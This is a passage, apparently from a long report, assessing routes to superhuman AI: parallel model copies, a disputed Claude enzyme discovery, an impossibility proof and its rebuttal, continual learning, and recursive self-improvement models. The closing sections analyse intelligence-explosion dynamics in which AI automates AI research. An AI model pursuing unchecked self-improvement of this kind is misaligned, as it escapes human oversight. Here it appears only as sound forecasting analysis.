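If developers built roughly human-level systems and had no further ideas, they could still run more copies of them. By the arithmetic in the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 50 tokens a second does about 7 × 10^12 FLOP a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 5% of its capacity could run about 700,000 copies, each producing words around 15 times as fast as people speak. If the model were ten times as large, the cluster could run about 70,000 copies. All the AI chips in use in early 2025 could run about 100 times as many copies as this cluster.

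Existing hardware could therefore run the 200,000 copies at human speed that DeepMind's standard requires, if each copy were as good as an expert. Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten more years of growth at the past rate would multiply the number of copies that could run by more than the world's population. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count the intelligence of collectives.

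### Which jobs divide well

Numbers help only with work that the copies can share out. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the greatest possible speed-up from n equal workers:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Here s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. The table compares teams of 20,000 and one million workers, each relative to a single worker.

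| Share of work in sequence | Speed-up with 20,000 workers | Speed-up with a million workers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 17,000 | 91,000 |

If even a thousandth of the project has to be done in sequence, a million workers finish only slightly sooner than 20,000. The human experts in DeepMind's comparison therefore already get most of the speedup that adding workers can provide. To finish ten times sooner, a collective of machines would have to do the sequential part faster than people do, or find a plan with fewer steps. The speed of each copy then matters more than the number of copies, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of each copy more than it limits the number. Some specialised chips ease that limit by keeping the whole model in fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and they already produce more than 1,000 tokens a second with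 mid-sized models.

The jobs easiest to divide among many agents are searches in which each attempt is independent and success is quick to recognise. A thousand agents can each look for flaws in a different part of an operating system, or each try a different approach to one theorem, because a proof checker will reject the failures. Developing a new scientific theory or designing a large machine is harder to divide, because each decision depends on earlier ones.

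### Do identical copies add anything?

Copies of a model may all have the same ideas, a doubt that Deutsch raised about clones of a person. Language models choose their words partly at random, so copies with the same instructions do produce different attempts. Whether this variation is enough depends on the problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. But more attempts won't help if the problem needs an idea that the model never has.

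Shared errors cause a similar problem when nobody can check the answer directly. If each copy is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than a single copy.

However, operators could train different copies as specialists. Genewein and colleagues imagine collectives in which very different specialists compete as in a market, as well as collectives of near-identical agents. A modest version of this specialisation already takes little computing. In Dettmers's work on code, specialising a mid-sized model on one private codebase took only a couple of GPU-days. Such specialists would have different knowledge but the same underlying design, and might still share its blind spots.

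On present evidence, more copies alone would probably not be enough. The GDPx and Epoch results include many tasks that the best single system fails, and a team gains little on a task if none of its members can do the crucial part. If each system could do expert work in every field and stay reliable for months, the remaining doubts would be about steps that must be done in order and blind spots the systems share. A faster collective might then meet DeepMind's definition without a new idea.

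### The 950-agent DNA search

The best-known test of a large team of AIs came in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search for unfamiliar protein families in DNA databases. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. If each copy did as much in an hour as a person would, that is about 20,000 hours of work, or ten years for one person. The copies narrowed about 200,000 candidates to a few and picked out a repeating pattern of DNA around a known type of enzyme, in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic credited Claude with the discovery and said its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

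Biologists disputed the finding's importance and novelty. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes the biologist Lucas Harrington. He argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does, which nobody had yet done in this case.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked at the University of Copenhagen, was on a team that had studied the same enzymes for four years and had discussed unpublished results with Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them, The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).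 Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

If the agents had no help from the Copenhagen results, the overlap is evidence in their favour, because they picked out something that specialists had thought worth years of study. But this is the kind of work that is easiest to split into parts. In the same month, a team of OpenAI's agents solved a mathematical problem that was harder to split up and carried a million-dollar prize, although one mathematician accused the models of using his work without credit.

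Finding out what the enzymes do requires laboratory experiments, all of which Anthropic's human scientists perform. A larger team of agents could propose more hypotheses for the scientists to test, but the bacteria would take just as long to grow.

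## Are there reasons to think machine learning cannot get there?

A mathematical proof could establish that machine learning will never produce a human-level system, whereas a low test score can't, because the next model may do better. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents such a proof, and concludes that nobody can feasibly build a human-like system by training it on examples of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation, so unlike Penrose they allow that some program could think, but they deny that anyone could find that program by machine learning.

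### The Ingenia theorem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real company has. Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behaviour as they like, free of errors and bias, and can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a chosen limit, that satisfies

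Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from B would look human. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than chance. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would look human, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n². A random choice succeeds 1% of the time, so the program has to succeed 1.01% of the time. If even that is infeasible, a convincing imitation of a person must be too.

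The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem that is already known to be hard, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, each example consists of a string of n bits, x, and a single bit, y. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to tell which. The argument then goes as follows:

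1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples.
4. If the program beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because the problem rules out anything in between. If it doesn't, there is no perfect program.

Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so Ingenia's method would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems "at best decoys".

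### The gap in the proof

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a mistake in the second step, which he explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the proof applies it to strings of bits that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on those strings. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every source of examples that a computer can sample quickly. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

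Human behaviour is one source, and it has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. The theorem treats human behaviour in the same way as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is also easy to generate but was designed to look as patternless as possible.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because its mathematics does not refer to people. The proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks have done this well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

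Van Rooij had stressed online that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows hash functions. His paper appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the theorem, and van Rooij and her colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human behaviour mathematically or show that some interesting part of it cannot be learned. People can encrypt messages by hand, for instance, and nobody could learn to predict the results without the key. But people who do this normally write down the intermediate steps, which would be useful training data. If the examples left out both the steps and the key, we would learn little about intelligence from a system's failure to predict the results.

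Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that something can be possible in principle but infeasible in practice, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But even if the theorem were repaired, it would apply only to imitating people. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires solving problems, and reinforcement learning against a proof checker doesn't depend on predicting what a person would do.

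A repaired theorem would also have to be consistent with the existence of people. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) notes that physical processes on Earth produced beings who use language. If no physical process could feasibly produce such beings, then either P = NP or evolution was exponentially lucky. Evolution could have been that lucky, as explained earlier, but that is a lot to assume.

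The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning show that a learner needs suitable starting assumptions, but not that neural networks lack them. Suppose a program has seen the right yes-or-no answers to some questions and must now answer three new ones. There are eight possible sets of right answers. If all eight are equally likely whatever the program has seen, any guess gets 1.5 answers right on average, so no method of learning is better than any other. In real problems, what the program has seen makes some answers more likely than others. Photographs of cats resemble one another, and networks designed to look for the same pattern anywhere in a picture learn to recognise cats much faster than networks that aren't.

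Guerzhoy sorted the best-known objections to language models by the kind of limit they imply. Some objections are that human-level language is impossible to compute, that computing it would take too long, or that a network could not represent it. He found that surprisingly many amount to the claim that models cannot learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. Whether they can depends on the data, the network and the task, so researchers have to settle it by experiment. Most sceptics in AI research accept that a machine could learn to think, but say that present methods lack a particular ingredient.

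### Learning after training

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters when they release it. The model therefore starts each task with the same parameters, unlike a new employee, who gets better at a job over months. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner, told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that he regarded language models as a dead end, partly for this reason. In his view, they learn to predict what a person would say and have no goal in the world by which to judge whether an action turned out well. He wants agents that learn continually from the results of their actions.

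A problem that Genewein and colleagues call self-delusion supports part of Sutton's view. Suppose a model learns from medical records in which doctors nearly always prescribe a certain drug for a certain disease. If the model then prescribes that drug as a guess, it may treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient has the disease. Records of other people's decisions don't teach it to distinguish its own guesses from evidence about the patient, but it can learn this by acting and seeing the results, as it does in reinforcement learning. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. Companies have therefore moved some way towards what Sutton recommends, though their models still usually stop learning before release.

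The main obstacle to continued learning is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so changing them to fit new material tends to damage what it learned earlier. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT tested SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own study notes on a passage and then trains on them. The model later answered 47% of questions about such passages correctly without access to the text, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But it did worse on earlier passages as the updates accumulated. Later that year, Google researchers proposed a network whose parts learn at different speeds, so that new material would disturb only some of them.

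Commercial systems mostly avoid the problem by letting a model keep notes and search them. This works well for facts but poorly for skills that take practice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and a long working memory might be enough. Genewein and colleagues still list learning beyond a model's context (the text it can take into account at once) among the large open problems. They add that many researchers are trying to solve it within the present approach.

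This ability matters more for meeting DeepMind's standard than for most office work, because a machine that must make ten years of a research field's progress in one year has to build on what it found in the first month. People do this largely by writing papers and textbooks for one another, and a group of models can do the same. It is unclear how much of an expert's skill would be lost when it is passed on in writing.

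### Learning from little data

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, considers poor generalisation the most basic weakness of present models. In a November 2025 interview, also with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements but something important would still be missing.

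A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much.

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that this comparison leaves out what children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to 1.2 × 10^14 bytes, about twice as much as 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each. LeCun concludes that text alone is too limited a source. Although the same figures could mean that children learn less efficiently than the comparison suggests, vision can't account for most of the gap, because children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, with far less sensory data. Evolution may account for more of it, since a baby's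 brain already has inherited structure.

In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens of training data but unlimited computation. By limiting how much the network memorised and combining several models, they matched a standard method that used about five times as much data. That gain is useful but far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

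A machine can sometimes make up for slow learning by running many copies. If it needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person, but 10,000 copies practise at once and share the results, the group learns ten times as fast as the person. This works for programming, where practice takes few resources, but not when there is only one example to learn from, as with a new pandemic.

### Models of the physical world

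LeCun's main objection is that language models lack a world model, by which he means an internal model that predicts the results of actions the system might take. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build systems around such models. Guerzhoy classifies this objection as another claim about learning. A large enough network can represent a world model, so the question is whether it will learn one from text.

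Experiments have given mixed results. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in Othello. They found that it had formed an internal record of the board position, and that when they altered this record, its choice of moves changed to match. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an account of reporting by the journal *Nature*, describes a less encouraging result from a group including Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT. The group gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of a single law of gravity it produced a different, incorrect law for each system.

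A model that has learned a wrong law can still predict familiar orbits well, and most training rewards only that. The error becomes serious when someone uses the model in a new situation, such as sending a spacecraft between planets.

Researchers have also trained world models directly. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings, an impressively small amount. Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories used it to plan how to pick up and put down objects, and succeeded 65% to 80% of the time. But a toddler can do these tasks, and nobody has shown that this approach leads to better scientific reasoning than language models already have.

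### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, makes the most far-reaching of these claims. He proposes that a system trained mainly on human writing may never get beyond human concepts. It could combine these concepts faster than people and remember more of them, but it could not add a new basic one. His reason is that symbols get their meaning from an experiencing agent who connects them to the physical world, and that computation alone cannot make this connection.

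Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as developers use today, but containing only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. It would have to start without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They suggest that models' rapid progress on tests may reflect mastery of what people already know and can check.

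The prediction seems right, but it also applies to people. Nobody alive in 1680 could have worked out general relativity by thought alone. Scientists needed another 235 years, along with telescopes, electrical experiments and several intermediate theories. A fair test would let the model make observations, write up its results and train its successors on them. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that whole societies developed human concepts through a slow process of this kind, and they suggest that AI might need interactive learning to do the same.

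In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of DeepMind tries to identify the missing step more precisely by distinguishing three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data for induction and could not have deduced his starting assumptions from anything else. He concludes that language models could prove the consequences of those assumptions but are "structurally incapable" of proposing them.

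*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) uses the example of Max Planck. In 1900, classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths, which is absurd. Planck assumed that energy comes only in fixed amounts. Neither the measurements nor the existing theory contained that assumption.

These are good descriptions of what Einstein and Planck did, but they don't show that a model can't do the same. An AI coding assistant that suggests why a program crashed is already proposing an explanation for a surprising result. Its explanations are usually of a familiar kind, and Zahavy could reply that new axioms are different. He would then need to explain why they would be impossible, and not just rare, for a system that can write any sentence a physicist can.

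*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) approaches this difficulty by measuring the length of the shortest solution a system can find with a given vocabulary and a given amount of searching. For example, astronomers who could describe the orbit of Mars only with circles had to combine many of them to get it nearly right, while Kepler, who used the concept of an ellipse, needed only one curve. A system without the right concept may try longer and longer solutions until it reaches its search limit. A general-purpose programming language can define any new concept that a computer can use, so on this account the barrier is the amount of searching needed to find a useful one.

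Some programs have formed concepts that nobody gave them. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that received the objects in simple mechanics experiments, the experimental settings, and the objects' positions over time. With no prior knowledge of physics, it introduced quantities such as mass and energy because they made the laws simpler. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues reported extracting ideas from its play that human games didn't contain and teaching some of them to four grandmasters.

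These examples count against the strong version of Lerchner's hypothesis, since neither program had experiences in any ordinary sense. But both programs worked in simple, well-defined settings. People had already decided to measure position and time, and the rules of chess never change. No AI system has yet invented a basic concept of physics from raw observations of the real world.

### Models trained on old texts

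In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested a version of the thought experiment that people could carry out. Developers would train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget the last century does not reliably remove its later knowledge.

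*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) found the same problem when it asked three leading models to reason within Aristotle's physics. They passed only 6 of 15 trials because they kept using Newton's ideas. One model passed four of its five trials and another failed all five. This shows how strongly the concepts in models' training influence their answers, though setting aside a familiar theory is a different skill from inventing a new one.

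Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) gives the sizes of the main ones:

| Model | Parameters | Latest text |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900 for Machina Mirabilis, a project that tried to get the model to come up with quantum theory and relativity. Hla gave it descriptions of experiments that the old theories could not explain, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. For relativity, he even supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. 张 reports that one of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model didn't develop the idea,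 and most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics books.

Talkie did slightly better on a different kind of novelty. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) showed models trained on text from before 1931 some programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. The models had 100 attempts at each problem, and their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly but steadily with scale.

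These results are weak evidence for an abstraction barrier because the models are so small. By the standard formula, training Talkie took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. The estimate given earlier for GPT-6 Astra is 20,000 to 40,000 times Talkie's figure. A modern model of Talkie's size would not discover general relativity either. The old texts are also poor training material. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns 30% as efficiently from pages scanned with conventional software as from pages that people typed out. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%.

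Successes would be hard to interpret too, because modern facts get into the training data through misdated documents and introductions added later to old books. Talkie, for example, learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Larger models will help only up to a point. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. Far less text survives from before Newton, so nobody can run the thought experiment as Genewein and colleagues describe it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests using artificial worlds with hidden laws as well. Researchers can make as many of these worlds as they need, and their laws can't leak into the training data.

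### New concepts in mathematics

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that solving an unsolved problem is the best evidence of creativity, and that rediscovering something known is poor evidence. By that standard, the proofs that AI produced in 2026 are better evidence than anything Talkie does, because they are new. Computers have checked many of them line by line.

These results clearly count against the view that models can only repeat what people have written. OpenAI's November proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which Maier describes, even contradicted what many researchers had expected. It is harder to tell whether the models also formed new concepts. Mullainathan examined an earlier case, from May 2026, in which AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős. According to 张, he considered it a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced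 some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He added that, unlike Einstein's leap, it still drew together ideas from the existing literature.

But most human mathematics also combines existing ideas. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that many discoveries consist of connecting known facts in a way nobody had noticed. If that is enough to outperform 20,000 experts on a problem, a system could meet DeepMind's definition on that problem without any conceptual revolution.

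The proofs are weaker evidence about what models can do in physics. In mathematics, people had already stated the problems precisely, and a computer could check the answers. Lerchner's hypothesis is mainly about getting from the physical world to symbols, a step that a mathematician can skip. The 2026 results therefore make a barrier within mathematics look unlikely, but they don't show whether models can find the right concepts where the data are messy and nobody has formulated the question.

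Genewein and colleagues think that the barrier, even if it is real, might limit only individual systems. A very large group of human-level AIs could still outperform any human organisation, at least on problems that can be solved with existing concepts.

### Who says the route is known?

Altman wrote in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", by which he meant AGI as traditionally understood. That June he extended the claim to superintelligence, writing that a lot of work was left but "most of the path in front of us is now lit". He didn't list the remaining steps in either essay, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has a known route in the sense used here. He also had an interest in persuading investors that it did.

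Other lab heads have been more cautious. Hassabis has repeatedly said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. In a 2026 report from his company, Genewein and colleagues go further, writing that there is "relatively broad consensus" that current methods, from pretraining to tools, are insufficient for human-level AGI. They expect that researchers may supply what is missing by extending these methods rather than replacing them. The consensus they describe is their impression of the field, and they don't cite a poll for it.

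The most widely quoted poll comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which published its report in March 2025. The panel asked AI researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The question was about scaling the approaches that existed at the time, when reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning had only recently become common. Someone who expected a few new ideas to lead to AGI within ten years could have given the same answer as someone who expected it never to arrive. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach.

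In an earlier, more precisely worded survey from 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 researchers in language processing whether scaling up existing techniques with the data and computation that might become available this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, though the researchers had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would.

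Larger surveys usually ask when AI will reach a certain level, without specifying the method. In late 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, if science continued without major disruption. This forecast is compatible with the AAAI result because it leaves more than 20 years for someone to find whatever present methods lack.

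## Could AI systems find the missing steps themselves?

If present methods lack something that superintelligence needs, AI systems might find it before people do. This is the idea behind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research. Brain emulation has a definite product and scaling has a definite procedure, but recursive self-improvement leaves open what the AI systems will discover, so nobody can check the plan for missing parts. The case for it depends on how much each improvement helps with finding the next.

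### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, set out the original argument in 1965. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes it, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
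3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that Good left the fourth step implicit, and it is also the weakest. Each machine might design a better successor, but the gains could get smaller or take longer each time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or research runs short of something else it needs.

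Good also started with a machine that already surpasses everyone and didn't explain how to build it. Recent versions of the argument start with AI that can do an AI researcher's job. Developers can reach that point sooner, but the argument then depends more on the feedback that follows.

### When progress speeds up

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work.

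The balance between these two effects depends on a number, r. It is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that anyone has done so far. To double efficiency once, researchers have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, with twice as many researchers to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

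2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work as the last, so a workforce twice as large takes 35% longer. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 1.64 times as much work, and the larger workforce finishes in 18% less time. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, the recent pace for language models according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

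| Time needed | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 20 months | 6 months | 2.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 87 months | 6 months | 1.0 month |
| All ten (a thousandfold gain) | 27 years | 5 years | 2.4 years |

When r is 0.7, progress never stops, but it becomes so slow that people would hardly call it an explosion. When r is 1.4, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 33 months, which is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the limit of software efficiency 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above that of the first fully automated system, which would leave room for far more than ten doublings.

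### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort doubles every nine months, r is 1.5.

Forethought's analysts collected measurements of efficiency from several fields. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. For language models, efficiency doubled about every eight months, before counting improvements made after pretraining. The analysts measured effort by the number of researchers and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than effort, which would put r above 1.

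Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI, counting the people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged these results in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They calculated that if AI took over all AI research and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. Their averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume it less than doubles the speed, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it exactly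 doubled the speed and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

Cunningham and colleagues counted both staff and computing for experiments as research effort. On their rough figures, efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which puts r at the threshold of 1. A small error in either figure would move r above or below it.

All these estimates come from years in which computing grew very fast. Chan and colleagues warn that some improvements, such as the transformer, help much more in large models than in small ones. Some apparent software progress may therefore have depended on extra chips, and r could be lower with a fixed number of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. An r above 1 is plausible but not established.

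### Three feedback loops

AI could also improve the chips it runs on and help make more of them. These loops are slower than the software loop because they involve more physical work.

| Loop | What AI would improve | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and code | Experiments, and training runs that can take three months or more |
| Chip design | The computation each chip can do | Making, testing and installing each new design |
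| Chip production | The number of chips made | Building factories, machine tools and power supplies, which takes years |

In 1985 Solomonoff described a simple version of the chip-design loop, which Ord retells. Suppose AI systems that design chips take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Computer speed would become infinite after four years, but faster thinking doesn't shorten the time a factory needs to make the chips.

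Ord calls the time taken by one trip round a loop its "generation time". He proves that if generation time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain in each generation. Growth could still be extremely fast. If each generation took three months, and successive generations improved efficiency 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, the total gain after a year would be more than 30,000-fold.

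With r = 1.4, the fifth doubling takes less time than a three-month training run. To keep up that pace, AI researchers would have to fit more than one doubling into each new model, or improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Developers already improve existing models this way to some extent, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far the approach can go.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled how research in one sector helps research in others, and added an economic loop in which AI raises output and some of the extra money pays for more research. They found that growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, with AI doing all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the equations reached a singularity,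 or infinite growth, within six years.

This suggests that a small amount of automation outside software could matter a great deal. In the simulation, tasks that are hard to automate did not change the result as long as automation advanced quickly enough. Sceptics doubt that it will, and the simulation can't settle the question because it assumes that pace. The six-year figure also can't be a forecast of infinite growth in the real world, because the equations would stop holding before growth became infinite.

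### How hardware could delay a rise in software

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares two effects of improvements in AI. Each improvement makes researchers more productive, but it also uses up an opportunity, which makes the next improvement harder. If the first effect is larger, small gains grow from one round to the next. Only gains that survive testing, training and release count towards the first effect.

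Burtsev shows that laboratories can reach this point together even if none reaches it alone. Suppose each 1% gain at either of two laboratories later produces a further 0.7% gain there and, through published papers and shared tools, a 0.4% gain at the other. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they can, because each 1% gain leads to further gains totaling 1.1% across the two laboratories.

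Burtsev then simulated several strengths of feedback. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and ASI 72 years later. The gap between them falls to about 12 years with moderate feedback and to less than six months with the strongest. These times are not predictions, because he chose the feedback strengths and the positions of AGI and ASI on his scale for illustration. The simulations show that feedback can shorten the step from AGI to ASI far more than the wait for AGI.

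These runs assume enough chips and electricity. To relax that assumption, Burtsev supposed that ASI needs 100 times as much computing as AGI, after allowing for better algorithms, and that capacity grows by about 28% a year. If capacity is twice what AGI needs when the AGI software is ready, it has to grow another 50-fold before anyone can run an ASI, which takes almost 16 years. In the scenario with moderate feedback, the ASI software would therefore be ready about four years before the hardware. If capacity starts at eight times what AGI needs, hardware causes no delay.

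Capacity has recently grown much faster than 28% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing grows 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a 50-fold increase would take a little over three years. But in Burtsev's fastest scenario the software would be ready in under six months, so the hardware would still take longer. The hundredfold requirement is a guess, and the delay would be shorter if ASI needed only a few times as much computing as AGI.

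### How much AI research does AI do now?

AI now does most of the programming at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

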